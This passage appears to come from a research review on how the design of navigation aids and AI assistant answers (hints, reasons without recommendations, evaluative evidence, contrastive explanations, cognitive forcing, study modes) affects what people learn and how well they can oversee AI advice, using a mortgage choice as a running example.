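The features a map emphasises seem to affect which kind of knowledge people gain. *Where are we going and where have we been?* (Stites, Matzen and Gastelum, 2020) describes an experiment by Löwen, Krukar and Schwering that compared maps of a route. Maps that emphasised local features, such as landmarks along the way, improved only route knowledge, while maps that emphasised larger structures, such as the boundaries of city districts, improved only survey knowledge.

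Münzer and colleagues found that the choice of what a navigation aid shows can also affect the journey itself. According to Stites and colleagues, people whose aid showed how places lay relative to one another learned more about the layout than people whose aid emphasised the route, but were worse at finding their way during the trip.

The reason is probably that a map of the layout leaves work for the user. If north is at the top and the walker is heading south, a left turn on the ground appears as a right turn on the map. The walker has to rotate the map mentally, which can cause mistakes but also requires thinking about how the streets fit together. Many phones avoid this by rotating the map to face the direction of travel. *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (Savino, de Bellis and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which rotating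 maps helped people follow a route but could make it harder to form a cognitive map.

Savino and colleagues also tested a simple way to show people the whole route. Students in Melbourne walked about 1.5 kilometres using Google Maps, either with turn-by-turn guidance or with only the route line on a map. A fellow student followed each walker and counted mistakes. The 195 walkers in the analysis made an average of 1.05 mistakes with the map alone and 1.27 with turn-by-turn guidance. When they sketched the route afterwards, the map-only group got 87% of the turns right and the turn-by-turn group got 86%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

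Walkers apparently lost little by giving up the instructions, but they didn't clearly learn more. The study was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Its route-sketching task also measured route knowledge, whereas seeing a whole map should mainly improve survey knowledge.

Maps can even make learning harder. Stites and colleagues led people through a former nuclear facility, much as hosts lead international nuclear inspectors. Some studied or carried a map, and others had none. People who rated their sense of direction as good were helped by a simple map but not by a detailed blueprint. People who rated it as poor learned less with a simple map than with no map. In both groups, those who consulted a simple map along the way were slower in a later memory test that included objects they had passed.

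### An overlay that did the difficult part

People can come to depend on a display that does the mental rotation for them. Salamon, Nicholls and colleagues (2025), in *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality*, trained 81 beginners to read a submarine's sonar display, which plots the direction of a ship's sound against time. North is in the middle of the plot whichever way the submarine is heading, so operators have to convert a position on the screen into a direction around them.

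In a virtual submarine control room, participants used a plot to point to where they thought an unseen ship was. After 40 attempts, about half the participants received an overlay that wrapped the plot around their heads and lined it up with the submarine's heading, so the ship's trace appeared in the ship's true direction. They could still see the original plot, and the researchers repeatedly asked them to use the overlay to learn how to read it. They made 40 attempts with the overlay, then a final 40 without it.

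On difficult trials, when the submarine was not heading roughly north, people with the overlay pointed 20 degrees more accurately than those without it. Once the overlay was removed, they were 14 degrees less accurate than people who had never had it.

The second figure is probably too high. Salamon and colleagues excluded people who did not perform clearly better than chance during training, which removed 13 of the 40 people without the overlay but only 3 of the 41 with it. The overlay had probably helped some weaker participants pass the cut-off, as AI help did in the first fractions experiment. The remaining participants in both groups scored almost the same on a test of mental rotation, so the uneven exclusions are unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

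Eye tracking showed that only some participants had come to depend on the overlay. The half of the overlay group who looked at the original plot most during training did as well in the final test as people who had never had the overlay. The group's worse performance came from the half who looked at the plot least. Participants chose where to look, so this doesn't prove that looking at the plot protected them. Designers could test this with, for example, an overlay that appears only after the user has read the plot and made a guess.

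### What the better designs cost

The experiments suggest four principles for designers, and each has a different cost:

| Principle | What people learned better | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the choice of path to the user | Survey knowledge, among newcomers to a campus | No extra walking distance |
| Tie instructions to lasting features | Route knowledge | No clear effect on driving or mental effort |
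| Keep a distant landmark in view | Angles between places, slightly | About a quarter more time |
| Show the whole layout | Survey knowledge, but perhaps not for people with a poor sense of direction | Worse wayfinding in Münzer's study, no extra mistakes in Savino's |

Naming landmarks is the easiest change to recommend, because it greatly reduced errors on the repeat drive with almost no drawback. It is less useful to someone who has to leave the route, which requires survey knowledge. The best evidence on how to teach survey knowledge comes from 24 newcomers at Microsoft and from Münzer's studies. People who follow a sound may take longer even if they walk no further, because they may stop at every junction to think.

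The designs that taught survey knowledge left people something to work out, so it may be hard to remove all the effort and keep the learning. Designers can still choose when to require that effort. Gramann and colleagues describe navigation systems that give less detailed instructions as users get to know an area, so that they do more of the work once they are less likely to get lost.

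## AI outputs designed to build understanding

The navigation aids that taught people the layout of a place mostly left them something to work out. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, borrowed this idea from an experiment by Dey and colleagues, who showed people their position on a map with or without arrows marking the turns. Both groups found their way equally well, but those without arrows learned more. Gajos and Mamykina asked whether people would also learn more from an AI that gave them a reason and left them to draw the conclusion.

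### Reasons without a recommendation

Participants chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat. The answers depended on eight facts about food, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, with three questions for each fact. Participants answered the first question without help, the second with whatever help the researchers were testing, and the third without help again. An improvement from the first to the third showed that they had learned the fact.

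Gajos and Mamykina tested each kind of AI help in a separate experiment, with between 221 and 268 people in each. For comparison, everyone also answered some questions without AI. They then found out whether they had been right and, for some of these questions, also read why. The table shows how much people learned, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means all mistakes disappeared.

| AI help in the experiment | Learned with the AI | Learned from "right" or "wrong" | Learned from "right" or "wrong" plus the reason |
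|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and reason together | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and reason | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Reason only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's choices while they were using it, but only giving the reason without a recommendation taught them more than telling them whether they were right or wrong. Gajos and Mamykina think this is because people can follow a recommendation without considering the reason for it, but have to use the reason when that is all they see.

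Making people choose first didn't help, even though they learned a lot from the same reasons when they were also told whether their answer was right. Perhaps people pay more attention to a correction than to advice they are free to ignore. The researchers had told participants that the AI was usually right but not always.

Nobody received a recommendation without a reason, so the experiments can't show whether adding a reason to a bare directive answer teaches anything. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to get the reason with or without a recommendation. Most participants in the first experiment were volunteers who wanted to see their own scores, while most in the third were paid. This difference is less worrying because a repeat of the third experiment with at least 270 volunteers had the same result. But green arrows on the screen pointed to the reason in the third experiment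 and to the recommended meal in the others, so some of the benefit may have come from the arrows.

The task was also very easy to reason about, since someone who has just read that avocados are fatty only has to spot the avocado. Even so, people who said they enjoyed mental effort learned more from the reason alone (0.39) than those who said they enjoyed it less (0.26).

An assistant of this kind would point out only that leaving the fixed loan early costs 3% and leaving the variable loan early is free. The borrower would have to connect the fee with their own plans.

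### Hints instead of answers

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), since published in PNAS, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared ways of practising mathematics in a randomised experiment in real classrooms. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with plain GPT-4, and a third with a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

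| Practised with | Practice score, compared with textbooks only | Exam score without AI, compared with textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with teachers' hints | 127% higher | About the same |

This is strong evidence that the form of an AI's output affects what people learn from it. Bastani and colleagues think that students used plain GPT-4 as a "crutch", and the hints removed most of the harm. But students with the hints did more than twice as well in practice as students with a textbook, and ended up knowing only about as much. The trial also can't separate the effect of good hints from the effect of withholding solutions, because it tested them only together.

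More recent work suggests that AI can improve learning, not just avoid harming it. Teachers in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) built assistants for their own courses. Some assistants coached students without giving away answers, but others explained concepts on demand or set practice exams, so an overall gain doesn't show which design was responsible. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students who used a language model in a guided way scored 16 points higher on an unaided quiz than those who used it freely. But the researchers grouped students by how they had used the model, and the interval for the difference ran from just below zero to 33 points.

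An assistant can also ask the user to do the explaining. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), some calculus students explained their reasoning in writing and a language model commented on it. After two failed attempts, they saw a good explanation. These students completed an average of only 17 problems, against 59 for students who only practised, yet both groups improved by about nine percentage points on similar problems. According to the paper's title, the students who wrote explanations also explained unfamiliar problems better. Explaining an unfamiliar problem is closer to having a mental model than solving a familiar one is, but each of these two groups had fewer than 30 students.

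An assistant that gave hints about the loan might ask how long the borrower expects to keep the house, then what the fixed loan would cost if they sold after two years. By working that out, the borrower does the calculation that the answer "fix" leaves out. But a beginner would first need to be told that the fixed loan has an exit fee.

### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. She does the same for any alternative you mention, but never gives an answer. Miller thinks most AI decision aids resemble Bluster and proposes "evaluative AI", which would resemble Prudence. Evaluative AI is the closest of these designs to a domain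 map, since it covers the alternatives and what would favour each.

Miller's argument rests on research into how experts decide. They use intuition to narrow the choice to a few likely options, then look for evidence that supports or undermines each. A recommendation interrupts this process by fixing the user's attention on one option. If the user finds the recommendation unconvincing, the system has little else to offer. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to think, and taking out a mortgage generally fits these criteria.

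In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but not which price it referred to, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

| Measure | Prediction and evidence | Evidence without the prediction | Evidence on every price |
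|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score, which penalises confident mistakes | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence on every price made the best judgments and took no longer than the others. But the researchers had chosen houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow the AI. Compared with a prediction, evidence on every price reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 percentage points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6. If those rates stayed the same as the AI's accuracy changed, the two effects would cancel out when the AI was right about 76% of the time (20.6 × (1 − *a*) = 6.6 × *a*, where *a* is the share of predictions that are right). Above that accuracy, people would lose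 more by rejecting good predictions than they gained by rejecting bad ones. But people might trust a better AI more, which would change the rates.

The experiment also suggests a limit to giving reasons alone. In a follow-up, 95 people explained their choices. Those who saw evidence without the prediction often ignored the evidence, apparently because they couldn't tell which price it supported. Gajos and Mamykina's participants did not have this difficulty with avocados.

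Other tests have been less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people who saw evidence for and against their options took longer to decide and made no better decisions, and many barely engaged with the evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared recommendations, explanations and evidence without a recommendation among 290 people judging whether a theme was present in a text. Performance was the same with all three.

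These experiments measured decisions. Le and colleagues didn't take the evidence away and test what people had learned about house prices, so evaluative AI might improve people's decisions without helping them build a mental model. That is a real possibility if many people only skim the evidence.

If a borrower proposed a fixed-rate loan, the assistant would explain that it makes payments certain and saves money if the variable rate rises enough, but costs more at today's rates and carries a fee for leaving early. It would then explain the advantages and disadvantages of a variable-rate loan. The borrower would learn about the exit fee even if they had never thought to ask about it.

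### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

An assistant can also keep the recommendation and change the explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) argue that an ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of the AI's choice, but people want to know why their own choice is worse. The researchers trained a simple model on ordinary people's choices to predict the mistake someone was likely to make. The AI then explained only how its recommendation differed from that mistake.

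In the experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. Natalie, for example, was 62, wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility, and liked exercising indoors in a group. The AI told participants that many people would choose resistance training for her. It recommended pilates instead because pilates would do more for her flexibility, although resistance training might build more muscle. Participants chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with one kind of help, and then for five more without help.

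| Help with the 14 characters | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Recommendation compared with a random alternative | 41% |
| Recommendation compared with the person's own choice | 43% |
| Recommendation compared with the choice most people would make | 47% |

People learned more from explanations that anticipated the likely mistake than from ordinary explanations, by 0.35 SD (95% interval 0.11 to 0.60). The difference was less than half a question out of five, but people were randomly assigned to one kind of explanation or the other. The result also shows that a recommendation doesn't always prevent learning. The gaps between the AI groups and the group without help are less trustworthy, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who performed close to chance from the AI groups but not from the group without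 help.

It is less clear that predicting the right mistake matters. The advantage over comparing the recommendation with a random alternative could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Comparing it with the person's own choice, the most accurate prediction possible, did no better than comparing it with a guess at what most people would choose.

People who learned more were also no harder to mislead. The AI was wrong about four of the 14 characters, and participants followed its bad advice 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Miller objects to contrastive explanations because they are designed to persuade people that the machine is right. Whenever the AI was wrong in this experiment, the alternative was even worse than its recommendation, so comparing the two could not lead anyone to the right answer.

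An AI could tell a borrower who might move, "Many people would choose the fixed loan to be certain of their payments, but the variable loan suits you better because leaving the fixed loan within two years would cost 6,000." This is almost as quick to follow as a directive answer, and it also corrects the assumption that there is no cost to fixing the payments.

### Showing people how much they hand over

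All these designs change what the AI provides. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) instead kept the help the same and told people how they were using it. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Most practised with an assistant that explained the method by default and gave the full solution only if they asked.

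After each problem, some participants read a short note from a language model about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The note ended by suggesting something to notice about their own understanding. A chart showed whether the work on that problem had been "All with you", "Mostly the assistant" or something in between. Other participants earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help, and another group had both the notes and this scoring.

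Participants who read the notes asked for the full solution on about 12% of problems, compared with 16% for other participants who had the assistant. They got 66% of the test right, compared with 60%. The points made people use the assistant less but didn't improve their scores.

Both benefits of the notes are borderline, since they are significant only on one-sided tests and the usual 95% intervals include the possibility of no effect. Participants took the test straight after practising. People who practised without AI got 65% right, so the notes, like the hints in the Turkish study, seem to have brought AI users level with them.

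The assistant's default of giving solutions only when explicitly asked may have mattered as much as the notes. People who had this assistant without notes or altered points scored 62%, not significantly worse than those without AI. In Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment, by contrast, most people with AI used it mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for a solution discouraged people from seeking one, though they didn't test their assistant against one that gave solutions straight away.

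The notes worked mainly by interrupting the habit of asking for one full solution after another. They didn't reduce the number of people who asked for at least one. But after getting one, people who read the notes asked for the next 56% of the time, compared with 70% for those who didn't. Such notes would suit a mortgage adviser, who could learn that the assistant had compared the last five loans for them and then try to say which would be expensive to leave early. They would be of little use to someone choosing one loan.

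### When more help teaches more

Some experiments show that the design that gives the least help is not always the best, because people do not learn only by working things out. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on diagnosing cancer from scans, people received different amounts of AI help with 15 cases and then worked without it. On later cases, average accuracy was 88% for people who had received full help, 82% for those who had received reduced help and 78% for those who had never had AI. Even the reduced help highlighted suspicious growths and estimated how likely they were to be malignant.

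In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, people who practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, including worked solutions, improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for people without help. Gajos and Mamykina describe an earlier experiment in which chess players learned from recommended moves when the explanations were good, perhaps because people who play chess are already thinking hard.

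A highlighted scan or a worked solution shows people what to do next time, as the rewritten cover letters did in Lira and colleagues' experiments. Removing a recommendation can therefore help if people would otherwise use it to skip the reasoning, but removing an example may prevent them from learning what it would have shown them.

### Maps, tables and diagrams

Caulfield and others want assistants to lay out a subject, but researchers have hardly tested this approach. A search of preprints from 2024 to 2026 found no experiment in which people received a concept map, a table of options or a diagram from a language model and then took a test without it. Such experiments may exist, but the case for AI-generated domain maps rests on indirect evidence.

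Some studies come close to testing AI outputs designed to build understanding. In *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), people learned from a book, the web or a chatbot, then drew concept maps that were used to measure their understanding. The AI did not provide the maps. *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) describes a programming course that set exercises as diagrams to discourage students from relying on language models. It reports a survey of 56 students about the exercises, but their opinions can't show whether they learned more.

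*Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025) tested analogies from a language model, which are also meant to show how the parts of a subject fit together. The analogies generally helped students answer science questions, but students seem to have been able to look at them during the test. One analogy covered how plasma cells release antibodies but left out which cells recognise the invader, and some students wrongly concluded that plasma cells do both. A table comparing two loans could mislead a borrower in the same way if it left out exit fees, because nothing in it would look wrong.

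Indirect evidence on whether domain maps build understanding is mixed. Kieras and Bovair's participants benefited from learning how a control panel's parts fitted together. But Melumad and Yun's participants learned less from ready-made summaries than from web pages, and an AI's domain map is also ready-made.

The break-even table for the two loans would make a good test. Researchers could randomly give each borrower the word "fix", a sentence about the exit fee, the complete table, or the table with the last column left blank to fill in. A week later, without any of these, the borrowers would have to decide what to do if a job forced them to sell after two years. If only those who had filled in the column could do it, designers would know that readers need to complete part of a map themselves.

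### Which designs have the best evidence

The list below ranks designs by the strength of the evidence that they leave people more capable without the AI than an ordinary AI answer would.

| Rank | Design | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hints instead of answers | Random assignment against plain GPT-4 in real classrooms | No better than textbooks on the exam |
| 2 | Explanation aimed at a likely mistake | Random assignment against an ordinary explanation | One task, tested immediately |
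| 3 | Reason without a recommendation | A clear gain over no help, found twice | No random assignment against a reason with a recommendation |
| 4 | Notes on how much people hand over | Random assignment against the same assistant without notes | Borderline results, tested immediately |
| 5 | User explains, AI comments | Equal gains from far fewer problems | Small groups, and no comparison with an ordinary AI answer |
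| 6 | Evidence for and against each option | Better decisions in one experiment but not in others | No test of learning |
| 7 | Domain map from an AI | None found | Untested |

Hints come first because the trial was large, took place in schools and compared two versions of the same AI. A designer who wants people to learn more than they would without AI has better reason to try explanations aimed at likely mistakes. However, the evidence for these explanations is one short experiment about exercise, which is a weak basis for redesigning an assistant that gives mortgage advice.

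Special designs probably matter most for people who only want an answer. Contractor and Reyes's students learned more with an ordinary chatbot, but they expected a test. The borrower expects no test, so has little reason to do the extra thinking unless the assistant's reply requires it.

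## What such designs cost and whether people will choose them

A hint takes longer to use than an answer, and someone given a hint can switch to another assistant that simply answers. So critics and defenders of direct answers also disagree about whether people will put up with designs that teach. Experiments on those designs provide little evidence about this, because researchers usually assigned each participant a design.

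### Making people think first

Three years before the experiment on choosing exercises, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, a blunter way to stop people from accepting whatever an AI suggests. The method interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision so that people have to think. Doctors already use versions of it, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

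In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. The ordinary designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Of the three forcing designs, one made people decide before seeing the suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one made them click a button to get it.

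| Measure | No AI | Ordinary AI help | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, which here means following the AI when it is wrong. But on meals where the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing also made no significant difference to results across all meals, so people must have lost most of what they gained when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, people found the ingredient in about 72% of those cases with ordinary help and 67% with forcing. If this rough estimate is correct, forcing would do more harm than good with an AI that was right more than about 80% of the time, unless people changed how much they trusted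 it.

Buçinca and colleagues didn't test what people could do afterwards without the AI. Gajos and Mamykina did, and found that making people choose first didn't help them learn. The evidence therefore supports cognitive forcing more as protection against bad advice than as a way to teach.

The paper's summary also states that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.6 with forcing and 3.8 with ordinary help, and their trust in it at 3.7 and 3.9. Neither difference was significant, though people did find the forcing designs more complex. The claimed trade-off is based on correlations in which people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. That would happen under any design if trusting people accept more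 bad advice. People also preferred either kind of AI help to none.

Buçinca and colleagues then split participants by how much they said they enjoyed mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed effort more. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers therefore worried that forcing mainly helps people who already do well. However, both groups improved by similar amounts on finding the ingredient alone.

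People who enjoyed mental effort liked and trusted the forcing designs less than ordinary help, while the others rated the two about equally. Perhaps people who would have thought about the problem anyway resent being made to. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing for people who are less inclined to think, and forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The second suggestion would also reduce the time users spend waiting. With a 30-second delay on every answer, someone who asks an assistant 20 questions a day would wait ten minutes a day. Unlike that person, the study's participants were paid for a 15-minute task and had no rival assistant to switch to.

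### When workers bother to check

People at work can usually decide how much thought to give an AI's output. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI in their jobs. For each use, the workers reported whether they had thought critically, how much effort it took, and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves.

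Lee and colleagues found that workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. Workers' thinking also shifted from gathering information and doing the task toward checking the AI's output and fitting it into their work. Their reasons for not checking included lack of time and not knowing enough about the subject to improve the result.

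The survey collected people's own accounts of their thinking at one point in time, so it can't show that AI made anyone think less. Workers may also have been right to trust the AI on tasks it does well. But the pattern gives some reason to doubt that users will ask for a domain map when they need one. A first-time borrower who has little confidence in their own judgment and a lot in the assistant's has the most to gain from a map but, judging by the survey, is among the least likely to question the answer.

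Microsoft Research, where most of the survey's researchers work, is more hopeful. It concludes from its survey work that people may check output less when they see a task as low-stakes, but naturally evaluate it more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. That protects people only if they know what is at stake. The borrower knows that a mortgage is important, but may still see fixing the rate as the cautious choice that needs no further thought.

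### Learning modes with an off switch

In 2025, three large AI companies let people choose between getting answers and being taught. Anthropic introduced a learning mode in April for universities that used its assistant, Claude, and opened it to other users in August. It asks students how they would approach a problem and guides their reasoning with further questions. Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini app in August. It takes people through a subject step by step, with diagrams, videos and quizzes.

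OpenAI launched study mode in ChatGPT in July 2025 for both free and paying users. OpenAI says it combines questions, hints, quizzes and explanations that highlight how topics connect, pitched at the user's level. According to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025), a student who asks for the answer outright is reminded that working it out is a better way to learn. But users can turn study mode off at any point in a conversation and ask for the answer again. Claude and Gemini users can likewise go back to ordinary replies.

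OpenAI launched study mode as a set of written instructions to its ordinary model. In *Introducing study mode*, it accepted that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and said it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked.

The Turkish school trial gives some reason to expect modes like these to help, but its researchers chose who got hints. A voluntary mode will mostly reach people who already want to learn. Those who only want to finish their homework would probably gain most from hints, but they have the least reason to turn them on. Only the companies can check whether this happens, by counting how often people choose a learning mode and how often they leave it halfway through a problem, broken down by what they were trying to do.

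### What developers tell their assistants to do

Most people probably never change the mode, so the default reply matters more. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, says the assistant should answer a question directly rather than list facts, then add its reasons and the relevant alternatives when appropriate. For example, if a user asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago, OpenAI counts "about 100" with no explanation as a violation and prefers the estimate followed by the assumptions behind it.

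For some decisions, OpenAI wants the assistant to help users "build tools rather than overreaching and making decisions for them". If someone asks whether to break up with a partner, the assistant should help them think about what has changed, and shouldn't answer yes or no. On legal, medical and financial matters, it should give information but not definitive advice. If someone asks whether to buy a company's shares, it could offer to set out the cases for and against. By that standard, it would be wrong to tell the borrower only to "fix". But OpenAI's stated reason is that such advice is best left to licensed professionals, which has nothing to do with what the borrower learns.

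The document is a statement of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* includes nothing new on direct answers or users' independence.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, deals with dependence more directly. It says reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude should then just provide the code. That changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on it isn't in their interest. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It accepts that people can reasonably trust sources they can't check, such as doctors and encyclopedias,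 but wants that trust to depend on whether the source is reliable.

"On reflection" is a sensible test but hard to apply, because Claude would have to guess what the borrower would think two years later, after paying 6,000 to leave a loan. OpenAI's rule is easier to follow, but it applies equally to a borrower and a trainee mortgage adviser who ask the same question.

### Who decides how much help is good for you

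Some object that designs that withhold answers are paternalistic. An adult who asks which loan to take has chosen not to spend the evening studying mortgages, and may have good reasons for that. A plumber who gave customers hints about their boilers instead of repairing them would soon lose business. OpenAI cites respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom as a reason for wanting models to follow users' instructions, within limits, even when some people might disagree with the result. To avoid paternalism, it also keeps as many of its rules as possible at a level that users can easily override.

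The objection also has a practical side. A domain map that nobody reads teaches nothing and makes every reply longer. If the assistant refuses to answer, users can go elsewhere. OpenAI likewise gives broad freedom to businesses that build on its models because it trusts that those that restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market".

One reply is that an assistant must have some default, and any default will influence what people do. The fraction experiments by Maier and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues differed in several ways, but together they suggest that many people who accept a full answer by default won't ask for one if the assistant starts with an explanation. Changing the default is much less paternalistic than refusing to give the answer, because people can still ask for it.

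The other reply, that people can't choose well if they misjudge what they are learning, is less convincing as a general rule. Google users overestimated what they knew, but people in the experiments on learning with AI mostly did not. People also choose to use turn-by-turn directions less as a journey becomes familiar. But a familiar route is easier to recognise than a gap in one's knowledge of mortgages.

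These arguments support changing defaults and telling people what an answer leaves out, but they don't justify refusing to answer an adult who has asked twice. The objection is weaker still when someone else has a legitimate say in how the person learns. In another of OpenAI's examples, a business sets up the assistant to tutor a 14- or 15-year-old and tells it to give only hints. The assistant should keep to hints even when the student demands the full solution. An employer could do the same for trainee mortgage advisers, since gaps in their knowledge will cost their clients money.

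### An answer with a short map

The obvious compromise is to give the answer and then a short map, much as OpenAI already recommends. Suppose one borrower in 20 has reason to expect a sale after two years, and that adding "unless you might sell within five years, because leaving early costs 3%" leads half of these borrowers to take the variable loan instead. If the variable rate stays at 4%, each borrower who switches saves 10,000, so the extra words, which take a few seconds to read, save readers an average of 250 each (0.05 × 0.5 × 10,000).

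That saving comes from a better decision. The compromise may teach much less than hints would, given how little Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned from recommendations that came with reasons. A short map is more likely to work if it is part of the answer, as in the sentence about exit fees, than if it follows under a heading that people can ignore. It should also name the mistake the reader is most likely to make, since explanations that did this taught people something even though they came with a recommendation.

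The best form depends on the stakes, how urgent the question is, and whether the person will face it again without help:

| Situation | Example | Form that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Oil is burning in a pan | Directive answer, with any explanation afterwards |
| Low stakes and unlikely to recur | Which cable fits an old printer | Directive answer |
| Low stakes and frequent, with a reliable tool always at hand | Converting currencies | Directive answer |
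| High stakes, with time to think | Choosing a mortgage | Answer containing the conditions that would change it, then the case for each option on request |
| Likely to recur, and the person must do or check it unaided | A trainee adviser comparing loans | Hints, or the person's own attempt before the answer |

An assistant can often infer the stakes and urgency from the question, but it usually can't tell whether the question will come up again, or whether the user is a borrower or a trainee. It could ask, but the user would then have to reply before getting an answer. OpenAI tells its models to weigh that inconvenience against the harm a wrong guess could do, which would favour asking about a mortgage but not about a printer cable. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may not need to ask, because someone who has requested five separate loan comparisons in a month is probably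 a trainee rather than a borrower.

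## Whether overseeing AI requires one's own model of the domain

Suppose an assistant recommends a fixed-rate loan to a client who may have to sell her house within two years, and a mortgage adviser has to approve the recommendation. The adviser's oversight has four parts, some of which require more knowledge than others. The table shows what each part involves and what might help an adviser who knows little about mortgages.

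| Part of oversight | What the adviser has to do | Help for an adviser without a mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the error | See that "fix" may be bad advice for this client | A rule that flags every fixed loan to someone who may move, or a second AI |
| Diagnosing it | Find that the assistant ignored the exit fee | A list of the facts the assistant used |
| Judging its importance | Weigh a fee of 6,000 against the client's wish for certain payments | A calculator for the fee, but little for the client's priorities |
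| Correcting it | Recommend another loan, or stop and ask for help | A colleague who understands mortgages |

Stopping the assistant takes the least knowledge, since an adviser with only a vague doubt can refuse to sign. But an adviser who refuses too often makes the assistant pointless, and refusing isn't always enough. The elder in Igloolik who led a search party off its GPS course had to see the danger and know a safer route.

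What people notice depends partly on what they already know. Matuschak describes studies by Gary Klein in which intelligence officers noticed very different things in their data depending on how they framed the situation. Expert officers did better largely because they had more framings. Similarly, an adviser who has never connected sale dates with interest rates may read that a client is changing jobs without seeing why it matters.

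### Operators who only watch

Engineers met this problem decades before AI assistants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plant operators, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who thought operators unreliable had automated whatever they could. This left operators mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

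An experienced operator changes a plant's output in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only watching the plant may have become a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than normal.

Bainbridge thought that knowledge of how a plant works fades in a similar way, because people most easily recall what they use often. She doubted that lessons could replace practice, since people develop this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing whether it works. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who must suddenly take over doesn't have time to do this.

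Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm helps, but someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Designers had usually installed the computer because it made better and faster decisions than the operator, so the operator couldn't check each decision and could only judge whether the results seemed acceptable.

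*The ironies of human factors* (2025) concludes that people who never had the skill wouldn't know what they were looking at or what to look for, and would be useless if they had to take over.

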